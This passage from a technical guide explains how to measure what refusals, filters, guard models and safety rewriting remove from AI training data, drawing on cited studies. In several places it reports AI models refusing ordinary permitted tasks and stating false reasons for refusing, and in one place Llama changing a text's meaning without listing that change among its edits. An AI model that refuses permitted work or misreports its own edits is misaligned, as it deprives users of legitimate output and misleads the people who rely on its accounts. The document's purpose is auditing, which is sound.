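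Rewriting human text triggers far fewer refusals. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models polish social media posts on contested topics such as abortion and feminism. Refusal rates ranged from 0.32% to 8.89%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.45%. Dai and colleagues found average rates between 1.2% and 3.9% for Wikipedia pages.

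Refusal rates can change without notice. Dai and colleagues saw GPT-4.1 refuse substantially more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 begin refusing text about medication abortion early that September. They did not establish why. A pipeline that runs for several weeks could therefore start losing text about a subject halfway through, and a test done before the run would not detect the loss.

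The wording of the instruction also affects how often models refuse. The blog post *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more* describes a small experiment in which models had to rewrite 100 harmful requests as harmless ones. When the instruction included the words "for AI safety research", Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but returned degraded or partial text, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. The author ran the set three times and calls the experiment quick, so it supports little more than the claim that stating a good purpose doesn't reliably reduce refusals.

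Weidener and colleagues tested how wording affects refusals more systematically, using four alternative system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a request) on five models. The two Anthropic models' refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while the other three models' rates changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. An operator who edits the system prompt during a run can no longer compare refusals from before and after the edit.

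### Declining and being unable

A generator may also decline because it cannot do the task. Von Recum and colleagues collected over 8,600 refusals from public training datasets and sorted them into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" covers refusals for reasons such as law, privacy or explicit content. "Cannot" covers cases where the model lacks a skill, has not received the necessary text, or is asked about events after its training data ends.

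An operator should count refusals of principle separately from formatting problems because they cause different gaps and need different repairs. If a generator can't handle long passages, the pipeline loses long documents on every subject, and splitting them into shorter pieces should fix it. Refusals of principle mainly remove documents on certain subjects, and splitting those documents won't recover them. A combined count could make a formatting problem look like a gap in the historical record, or hide a real gap among formatting problems.

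Sorting refusals by reason is difficult, partly because models often give none. When four people independently labelled 501 refusals for von Recum and colleagues, all four chose the same single category only 27% of the time. The sample deliberately favoured unusual cases, and people often confused similar categories such as legal compliance and hazardous information, so agreement on the two broad headings should be better. The team's best classifier matched the majority of annotators 52% of the time, about as often as the best general model. It cost roughly half a cent per thousand refusals, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. It could do a cheap first sort, with people checking a sample.

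The reason a model gives for refusing may also be false. In Dai and colleagues' first run, GPT-4.1 refused 166 pages and gave length as the reason for 103 of them, although it repeated many longer texts. The team later began cutting such pages to their first 19,000 characters and trying again. Some of these retries succeeded, while others failed with the same stated reason. In other replies, the GPT models cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

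### Partial refusals and empty replies

Some refusals occur after the model has started the task. *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’* (Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini Advanced stopped midway through digitising a Nazi German document and returned a message that it could not complete the task. A pipeline that checks only whether the generator returned text would accept the partial output as the whole document. The message also sounds like a report of inability, though the document's subject suggests a refusal.

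Some replies help only in part or add reservations, and a yes-or-no count of refusals misses them. Weidener and colleagues found this pattern in nine of 18 leading models on the riskiest questions. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examined how models discuss books that people have tried to remove from American libraries and schools. The models seldom refused outright. They mostly responded with warnings and hedged language, which varied with the type of book and the framing of the question. Detecting text that a generator has softened in this way requires comparing it with its source.

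Empty replies are easier to detect but easy to ignore. Tekgürler's German test produced only one empty reply without a safety flag, but that translation was lost as completely as if the sentence had been blocked. Readers notice bad translations, as Tekgürler points out, but they may not notice when one is missing.

Researchers disagree about whether to count replies that fail to comply without saying so, which makes their refusal rates hard to compare. Dai and colleagues leave them out, and von Recum and colleagues treat them as malfunctions. Tsirtsis and colleagues count empty or garbled output as refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) labels replies as direct answers, direct refusals or indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. This last approach suits a pipeline best, provided the operator also reports the two kinds separately.

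### A procedure for counting losses

The operator should label each seed's subject before generation, because a failed call produces no output to classify. The pipeline should then store every failed call with its seed, full instruction, model version, date, attempt number, and whatever came back, including error codes. These records form the generation part of the removal log.

Next, the pipeline retries each failed call a fixed number of times with the same instruction. The operator should choose that number in advance and report failures after both the first attempt and the last. Suppose a generator refuses a passage 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance of three refusals in a row is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so reporting only the final failures would make a strong tendency to refuse look fairly mild.

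The operator then classifies what remains by cause.

| What came back | Count it as | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| An error or filter code that cites safety | Blocked request | Record the code and category |
| A reply that declines because of harm, law or privacy | Refusal of principle | Keep the seed for review |
| A reply that blames length, missing text or lack of skill | Inability, provisionally | Fix the stated problem and try once more |
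| Text that stops early or leaves out part of the task | Partial refusal, if a reader confirms it | Compare it with the seed |
| Nothing, with no code | Unexplained empty reply | Count it separately |
| A time-out or a notice of too many requests | Technical failure | Send it again later |

If a model still declines after the operator has fixed the stated problem, the failure should be counted as a refusal of principle or as "unexplained". An output much shorter than its source passage is worth checking, since a 400-word account translated into 100 words is probably missing content.

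Refusals and blocked requests are not always easy to tell apart. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which they interpret as a sign of standard templates on the provider's service. A provider's moderation layer may therefore return a message that reads like the model's own refusal, so the operator should note when many replies share identical wording.

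A language model used as the classifier can also fail. Von Recum and colleagues could not assess OpenAI's o1 as a classifier because the model often refused to classify the refusals. Weidener and colleagues took the majority label of three judge models. One judge came from NVIDIA, so when they added an NVIDIA model to the test, they had two judges from other companies assess it. Whichever method an operator chooses, a person should read a sample from each subject, including replies that the classifier labeled complete.

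Finally, the operator reports the results by subject. The figures below are invented, for a pipeline with 100,000 seeds and three attempts per seed.

| | War and massacre | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Failed on the first attempt | 500 (25%) | 1,470 (1.5%) |
| Failed on all three attempts | 380 (19%) | 490 (0.5%) |
| – blocked requests | 290 | 90 |
| – refusals of principle | 70 | 60 |
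| – inability | 15 | 320 |
| – unexplained empty replies | 5 | 20 |

The pipeline lost 0.87% of its seeds overall, a loss few operators would investigate. But it lost 19% of its seeds about war and massacre, mostly to moderation software whose settings the operator may be able to change. Most other losses occurred because the model couldn't do the task, so an operator who saw only the total would have tried to fix the wrong problem. The same counts can be used to calculate the generation step's share of relative retention.

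Failure rates are less certain for subjects with few seeds. If three of 20 seeds about an obscure war fail, the measured rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%. The operator can test more passages on that war, or combine it with similar conflicts, before concluding that the generator's failure rate is different for it.

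## Auditing what filters and guard models remove

An auditor samples the text that entered a filter, labels each item by subject, author or the people it mentions, reruns the filter and compares removal rates across these groups. The auditor then reads some of the removed items to see how many should have been kept under a stated standard, and some of the kept items to see how much harmful text got through.

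### The word list behind C4

C4 is an English corpus used to train models such as T5. Its makers took the text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discarded every page that contained a word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the list.

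The version of C4 made without the word list has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, while C4 itself has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The list therefore removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. On average, a removed document was more than three times as long as a kept one, because a single listed word is enough to discard a document and longer documents have more chances to contain one. A full-length war memoir, for example, would probably be removed.

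Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents the list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The other 69% of documents may still include obscene pages, because a cluster about law can contain them. Dodge and colleagues also read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. The list had removed legitimate discussion of same-sex marriage, but most of the sample was the kind of text it was meant to catch.

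They then used a classifier, trained on tweets and US census data, to assign each document to its most likely variety of English. The last column below is calculated from their removal rates.

| Most likely variety | Removed by the list | Relative retention against White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.72 |
| Other | 7.2% | 0.99 |
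| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 1 |

### Whose pages filters drop

Dialect is only a rough clue to who wrote a page. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's self-described interests, occupation and location from it, and ran ten quality and English-detection filters on another page from the same site. They did not test safety filters, but a safety audit could use the same method.

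Several quality classifiers acted like topic filters. Those trained on pages linked on Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites, and several gave low scores to the pages of estate agents and home inspectors. One English detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Topic explained part of this gap, because 29% of the East Asian sites belonged to a cluster about products and equipment that scored poorly everywhere. To separate regional bias from topic bias, Lucy and colleagues ran a regression that held topic and page length constant. Pages linked to Asia still scored lowest of all regions on every English detector.

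Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They compared equal numbers of texts in this variety and in White Mainstream English from a large web collection. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language texts lower average scores, making them more likely to be removed. The study did not apply cut-offs to the scores, so it shows the direction of the bias but not how many documents a pipeline would lose.

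The labels are also a problem. Deas and colleagues selected texts with the same dialect classifier as Dodge and colleagues, and asked three native speakers to check 1,054 of its choices from C4. The speakers found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The filter test used texts with a probability of at least 0.8, so much of the "African American" sample may have been keyword lists that a quality filter ought to drop. The White Mainstream texts were also about 50% longer on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the model-based filters they tested favoured longer pages.

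The same doubt applies to the 42% removal rate for C4. Deas and colleagues' own document counts for the two versions imply a similar loss, 37%, but those counts rely on the same classifier. A separate tool that detects grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", gives better evidence. The word list reduced the frequency of every construction the tool measured, and rappers' names can't explain that. The list probably removes African American Language disproportionately, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

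### Using a word and mentioning it

Suppose an officer in the soldier's memoir calls the villagers vermin before the massacre, and a survivor later writes that the officer called them vermin. Philosophers of language would say the officer uses the word and the survivor mentions it. A word list checks only for the string "vermin", so it either removes both the abuse and the testimony or keeps both.

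Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how often classifiers mistake rebuttals for the harmful speech they answer, in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They paired hateful or false statements with replies that rebutted them. The longest run of words that a reply shared with its target averaged 3.4 words. Perspective, a widely used moderation service, marked 20% of the replies to hate speech as hateful, based on its toxicity score. GPT-4 marked 8.9% of the same replies as hateful, and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation.

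Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without, although the percentages suggest that only about 20 replies had any. The difference matters for historical writing, where witnesses and historians quote perpetrators at length. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jewish people, but under 1% of those that defended migrants.

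Gligorić and colleagues removed most of these errors by explaining the distinction in the prompt, giving examples and asking the model to reason step by step. GPT-4 then flagged 1.6% of the replies to hate speech, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6%. Newer models may need less help, but a pipeline that filters billions of pages often relies on classifiers that use less compute and take no instructions.

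Some developers have tried to build the distinction into such a classifier. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) divided web pages into safe, "topical" (for example, a news report about a riot) and "toxic" (for example, a call for one). They had GPT-4o label pages under this scheme and trained a small model on the labels. When the small model classified a page as toxic, GPT-4o's label matched 92% of the time for sexual content but only 59% of the time for hate and violence. Most of the small model's false alarms were pages that, like a massacre memoir, reported an incident without endorsing it.

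### Seven filters and the people they remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) begin *What Are They Filtering Out?* by surveying 55 technical reports on language models to see how developers filter harmful text. They found eight types of strategy, including relying on trusted sources such as Wikipedia, word lists, toxicity classifiers and website blocklists. The reports on ten of the models they list, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mention no such strategy. For a few years developers documented their filters in more detail, but most newer reports describe them only in general terms, much as the Beam report does.

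They then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They used Wikidata, a public database, to sort every mention of a named person by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
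|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

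Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters increase the underrepresentation of women. The direction is fairly consistent, but the effect on the dataset is small. The C4 word list removed mentions of Western women at 1.8 times the rate for Western men, yet it kept 95.8% of the mentions of women and 97.7% of the mentions of men, a relative retention of 0.98. The quality filters removed far more text, and they removed mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women. An audit that reports only the ratio of removal rates can make a filter look much more damaging than it is.

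Part of the gap also comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it was not among the most common in the unfiltered text. An operator who wants to exclude pornography would accept that loss. The figures don't show how much of the gap would remain without pornography.

The filters often flagged different sentences as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Choosing a filter therefore also means choosing a definition of harm, even if that definition isn't written down.

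### Four filters and three guard models

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended this work to guard models. They collected 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl and looked for sentences that mention people by gender or by region of origin. They tested four filters:

- the C4 word list, which they call the Shutterstock lexicon;
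- the Hatebase slur list;
- the Dolma classifier;
- HateBERT, a model trained further on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse.

The guard models were Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and MD-Judge, from academic research. Qwen3Guard can also label text "controversial", which the main analysis counts as unsafe.

Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Two systems that each flag 10% of sentences at random will agree on 82% of all sentences, mostly ones that both pass. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

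| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| C4 word list and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 |
| C4 word list and MD-Judge | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |
| C4 word list and Llama Guard | 0.25 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more with a crude word list than with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model. The guard models may be reacting to the same sexual vocabulary as the list, or they may be right that sentences with such words are often pornographic. Kappa alone can't distinguish these explanations. Kappa also depends on how common flagged text is, and sentences flagged by a filter make up nearly a quarter of this sample, far more than on the web.

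The next table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention each group.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
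| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The word list and all three guard models flagged transgender mentions between 1.5 and 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, and flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But the figures don't support Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that all the filters and guard models over-flag marginalised groups. Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. Llama Guard also flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men (18.9% against 19.4%), as did MD-Judge (23.8% against 31.3%).

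Differences between regions were larger. Llama Guard flagged 6.5% of Western European mentions, 51.8% of East Asian ones and 95.9% of Central American ones. The word list flagged 99.3% of Central American mentions, and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%.

### What the flag rates measure

All these rates come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The word list's 76.8% is therefore a share of the transgender mentions that at least one filter caught, and it doesn't directly measure how many transgender mentions the list would remove from the web.

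An invented example shows how misleading such a rate can be.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences on the web | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by any filter | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged by the word list | 770 | 970 |
| Word list's rate among flagged sentences | 77% | 48.5% |
| Word list's rate among all sentences | 0.77% | 0.97% |

The word list looks much harsher on group A, but it removes more of group B.

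The guard models' rates are less circular because these models didn't select the sample. But the rates still cover only sentences that a filter had already flagged, often for a sexual word. Each guard model also flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of 257,210 other sentences from the same documents, which no filter had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues don't break these rates down by group, although that would come closer to answering their question.

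The experiment with named people supports the same conclusion for women, since it measured removals as a share of all mentions and also found that the word list removed mentions of women at a higher rate. No comparable figure supports the result for transgender people. That result may still be right, but some of the difference could come from what the sentences describe. An auditor could test this by replacing the identity word in each sentence, for example "transgender" with "cisgender", and checking whether the filtering decision changes.

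The Central American result needs the most caution. Stranisci and colleagues report 9,975 sentences across all regions and at least 50 for each region they analyse, but their text and tables give no count for Central America. Hatebase's rate of 0.2% implies at least 400 sentences, because even one flagged sentence in a smaller sample would produce a higher rate.

But the 400 sentences may come from only a few websites. If one site repeated the same advert hundreds of times, each copy would count as separate evidence. Stranisci and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated kappa, by resampling whole documents, but their confidence intervals for flag rates treat every sentence as independent. It is also odd that the word list flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences when the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% and Hatebase 0.2%. Nearly all of them therefore entered the sample because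 they contained a word on one mostly sexual list, which could happen if they came from similar pornographic pages. Until someone counts the documents and websites involved and reads a sample, the result shouldn't count as evidence that filters remove nearly everything about Central Americans.

### What the annotators would have kept

Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences. For each one, they decided whether they would remove the document it came from, and could explain what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged.

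Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed. When one system flags a sentence and another passes it, the annotators must contradict one of them. This makes the systems look worse, so these percentages are not error rates for the web.

An auditor can correct for this by weighting each type of sentence by its share of the full dataset. Suppose annotators would keep 95% of disputed sentences and 70% of undisputed ones, and disputed sentences make up 70% of the sample but only 30% of the full dataset. The keep rate would be 87.5% in the sample and 77.5% after the correction. Stranisci and colleagues report no such correction.

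The annotators also had no written policy to apply and weighed the downsides of keeping a text against those of removing it, so their judgments don't measure over-flagging. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but because they chose to keep most of them, chance agreement was high and kappa was only 0.46. Stranisci and colleagues call this a first-pass audit and say that two people can't represent the range of views on harm.

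The annotators' reasons are more useful than the percentages. Stranisci and colleagues grouped the reasons into categories, and the table shows those they paired by topic.

| Topic | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as commodities | 41 | Makes sex workers visible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Represents a group | 37 |
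| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Expresses a political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Gives practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

Practical information was the most common reason to keep a text. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and an annotator objected that removing it would deprive patients of health information. The annotators' decisions on two adverts are harder to reconcile. They marked one for webcam performers for removal because it objectified sex workers, but recommended keeping one for call girls in Hyderabad so that sex workers would not feel unrepresented. A written standard would need to rank these two concerns.

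### Harmful text that filters miss

Filters that remove too much legitimate text can also let through a lot of harmful text. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl even after filtering. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) found that explicit pictures also remained in a dataset of images and captions after filtering.

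In the 2026 audit, MD-Judge flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or harmful portrayals of groups that all four filters had passed. Llama Guard's flags on text the filters had passed mostly concerned privacy and intellectual property, which none of the filters was designed to detect. The audit's annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guard-flagged text they read, so a guard model's flag is weak evidence that a sentence is harmful. Stranisci and colleagues nonetheless treat these flags as harm that the filters missed.

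Mendu and colleagues offer firmer evidence because they checked their labelling method against two human experts, who labelled 491 web pages. Given detailed instructions, GPT-4o found 79% of the pages the experts considered toxic, and the experts agreed with 87% of its toxic labels. Perspective found only 51% of the toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues then used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer web corpus.

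| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all categories | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic, sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical, all categories | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Topical, hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

C4 contains far less toxic sexual content than the raw crawl, but at least as much toxic content involving hate and violence. This fits C4's blocklist, which is made up largely of sexual words, since a writer can call for violence without using any of them. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the experts' 491 pages contained far more harmful text than the web does, and GPT-4o's labels are probably less precise where such text is rare.

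Neutral discussion of hate and violence, shown in the table's topical rows, takes up more than twice as large a share of C4 as of the raw crawl, which complicates the case against filters. Mendu and colleagues attribute this partly to quality filters, which remove shopping sites and so leave proportionally more news, health and law. The table can't show how much each filter contributed, because the three samples are not successive stages of one pipeline. But it does show that a subject can lose documents to a word list and still take up a larger share of the finished corpus. An auditor should therefore measure relative retention across the whole pipeline as well as at each filter.

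Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. GPT-4's improvement after better instructions suggests using a low-compute filter for the first pass and having a more capable model reread the flagged text on subjects where mention is common, such as war, medicine and law. This recovers text that the first filter wrongly flagged, but it doesn't catch harmful text that the filter missed.

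To estimate those misses, an auditor has to read text that passed the filter. If the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen passages on a subject and finds nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. For removed text, the auditor should draw a random sample from each subject, judge it against the written policy without seeing the filter's score, and record how many documents and websites the passages came from. A classifier's labels can replace some of this reading only if the auditor has tested the classifier on similar text. Old documents are a particular problem because most classifiers were trained on modern ones.

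## Checking text that was rewritten to be safe

Rewriting "soldiers shot forty villagers" as "the village suffered losses" doesn't change the number of documents about war, as a deletion would, so the subject's relative retention stays at 1. The change may not show up in document length either. In *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model removed the abuse from short hateful posts, and the average post became about 4% longer.

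Three projects have printed some of their rewrites next to the sources, which shows what can change.

### Scoring old books and newspapers

The French AI company PleIAs builds training data from out-of-copyright books and newspapers, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company screens them for toxicity. An existing classifier, trained on modern web text, did badly on this material. It gave a toxicity score of 0.99 out of 1 to a Bible passage about food laws and tithes, and 0.97 to a French text quoting an inscription on a church bell.

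Arnett and colleagues therefore wrote their own standard. Each passage gets a score from 0 to 3 for each of five kinds of harm: bias about race or origin, bias about gender or sexuality, bias about religion, bias about disability, and violence and abuse.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions stereotypes or violence without promoting them |
| 1 | Implies a biased belief or hints at violence |
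| 2 | States a biased belief clearly, but not aggressively |
| 3 | Promotes hatred or one group's superiority, calls for violence, or makes stereotypes persuasive |

They tried three models as labellers. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and tended to score too high, GPT-3.5 tended to score too low, and Llama 3.1 came closest to human judgement. Llama then labelled 2 million passages in nine languages, which PleIAs released as the Toxic Commons dataset.

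Very little human judgement supports that choice. According to the paper, people labelled 15 passages for comparison, but the appendix prints 17. All 17 are from American newspapers, so nobody checked the labels in the other eight languages this way. In three of the printed explanations, the objection is to the word "Chinaman", which the passages don't contain.

All the models reacted most strongly to violence, and Llama was sensitive to almost any description of it. One test passage reports a grocery store brawl in which two men knocked out four Native Americans with a hammer and shop weights. The human annotators scored it 0 for violence, while Llama and GPT-3.5 scored it 2. Claude refused to score it until the prompt included an example. Under the written standard, a sober account of a massacre should also score 0, but these results suggest that Llama would score it higher.

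### Celadon and the rule for rewriting

Labeling 100,000 passages with Llama took 3.4 hours, which is too slow for a large corpus. Arnett and colleagues used about 640,000 of Llama's labels to train Celadon, a small classifier that does the same work in five minutes. They tested Celadon against Llama's labels, so the test measures how well it copies Llama, including Llama's mistakes. Of the passages that Llama had scored 0 for violence, Celadon gave 16% a higher score. Of the passages that Llama had scored 3 for racial bias, Celadon gave 21% a score of 0.

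The five scores are added up to decide what happens to a passage.

| Scores | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Total of 3 or less, with no single score of 3 | None |
| Total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 and nothing else | Llama writes a content warning |
| Total of 7 or more | Llama rewrites the passage |

Since no category can add more than 3 points, a passage must score in at least three categories to reach 7. An ordinary battle scene therefore gets a warning at most. An account of a massacre is more likely to be rewritten, because the killers' words may add points for religion and origin. If Celadon gave the soldier's memoir 3 for violence, 2 for religion and 2 for origin, the pipeline would send it to Llama for rewriting.

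Llama can return a passage unchanged if it finds nothing toxic. *Detoxifying the Commons*, the release announcement, reports that about 1% of the data was rewritten.

### What the printed rewrites changed

Arnett and colleagues prompt Llama to "mask the problematic nature" of a text, keep the style and content as close as possible to the original, and list its edits. They print two of the results but report no measure of how well meaning survives, so these examples are the main evidence.

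The first source is a newspaper article about John Langston, a Black candidate contesting a Virginia seat in Congress. Langston said that supporters of a rival Republican, Mahone, "stole votes cast for him". In the rewrite, they "mishandled" the votes, which turns an allegation of fraud into one of carelessness. Llama's list of edits includes this one, with the explanation that it reduces the tone of accusation.

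The article mocks the government for its "faculty for disposing of" Black politicians in a way that pleased white Republicans, and it refers to the politicians with a slur. The rewrite changes this to a faculty for "addressing the concerns of African American leaders". Llama's list of changes includes the removal of the slur but omits a more serious change, the new verb, which reverses the meaning.

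The second source criticises white Southerners who refused manual labour and left it to Black workers. Llama replaced "whites" and "blacks" with "wealthy landowners" and "laborers". This turned an article about race into one about class, and one sentence now says that the servants and porters "are laborers". The original has the phrase "pure cussedness", which the scanning software garbled, in quotation marks. Llama replaced it with "pure laziness", kept the quotation marks, and left this change off the list.

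Neither article would qualify for rewriting based on the human annotators' scores. The first would get a warning and the second would be left as it is, so the examples show the prompt applied to milder texts than the rule would select. Harsher texts may change more. Arnett and colleagues note that when a passage contains only a toxic belief, Llama rewrites all of it "in an anti-toxic manner". An article that argued for racial hatred could therefore enter the dataset as an article arguing against it.

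### What users of Common Corpus can see

PleIAs's main dataset, Common Corpus, holds about 2 trillion tokens, including 886 billion from its collection of old books and newspapers. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) write that they developed a pipeline with Celadon to "filter" the public-domain text, but their section on toxicity doesn't specify whether this meant deleting passages, adding warnings or rewriting. *Detoxifying the Commons* describes only warnings and rewrites as the treatments PleIAs chose.

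The published list of fields for each document includes the title, creator, licence, language and date of creation, but no toxicity score or mark for rewritten text. If the corpus contains a rewritten article from 1890, these fields wouldn't distinguish it from an untouched one. One use that Langlais and colleagues suggest for the corpus is training models only on text from before a chosen date. A 2024 rewrite that kept the original date would introduce modern wording into such a model's training data.

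Correcting scanning errors, like safety treatment, can put modern text under an old date. PleIAs uses a language model to make these corrections, and Langlais and colleagues say that on badly damaged pages it can act as a "synthetic rewriting tool". Some passages in the earlier paper seem to contain modern text. One, labelled as coming from an American newspaper in the public domain, describes terrorists who recruit on social media. Another switches from a violent oath to a model's refusal and an offer to help with something else. The correction step may be responsible, but the paper doesn't explain either passage.

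For many documents, the identifier links to the original, so an outsider can compare the two versions. This is an advantage over datasets that keep only the rewritten text.

### Recasting web pages as lessons

Maini and colleagues changed their sources much more freely. Their rewrite of the Duluth postcard opens without the place or the year. They prompted the generator to turn sources into podcasts, textbook chapters, talks between parent and child, and other forms, usually for middle school students. It had to keep the core ideas, explain why sensitive ones are sensitive, and make every sentence safe when read alone.

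The last requirement, that text be safe when read alone, is hard to meet with historical sources. An officer's order to burn a village does not meet it, so a generator that follows the prompt may paraphrase the order. Under the prompts, the generator must also remove or rephrase propaganda, which historians often need to quote.

Maini and colleagues found that their first prompt produced text that was "overly sanitized" and often skipped critical details, and a second still left out key points. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better. They judged the outputs by reading them and asking GPT-4o what was missing, but they don't report a score for how many facts were kept.

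When they added rewrites to a training set of only the safest pages, the trained model's average over nine standard tests rose from 42.7% to 43.5%, but the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 34.6% to 33.0%. The model trained on unfiltered pages scored 35.2% on TriviaQA. These differences are small and could be chance. The average can't show that names and dates survived the rewriting, because most of the nine tests measure other abilities.

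### Rewriting only the toxic parts

Shao and colleagues tried to change as little as possible. One model receives a hateful post and an instruction to rewrite it acceptably. A smaller model, trained on hate speech, predicts each next token alongside it. The system then lowers the scores of tokens that the hate-speech model favours much more than the rewriting model does. If δ is the distance between the two models' predictions, the strength of the correction is

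α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)),

which rises from 0 towards 1 as the predictions diverge. A larger α also means that the system lowers the scores of more tokens.

The system writes 18 versions of each post and picks the one with the highest average of two scores, which are one minus the version's toxicity and its similarity to the original. A model measures similarity by turning each text into a vector and comparing the vectors' directions. For example, a faithful version with a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.92 would average 0.81, while a vaguer one with a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.80 would average 0.89, so the system would pick the vaguer one.

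In a simplified test with three versions per post, the average similarity was 0.87. That sounds high, but the system had used similarity to choose the versions, and without this selection the average was 0.85. The printed examples show what such a score can miss:

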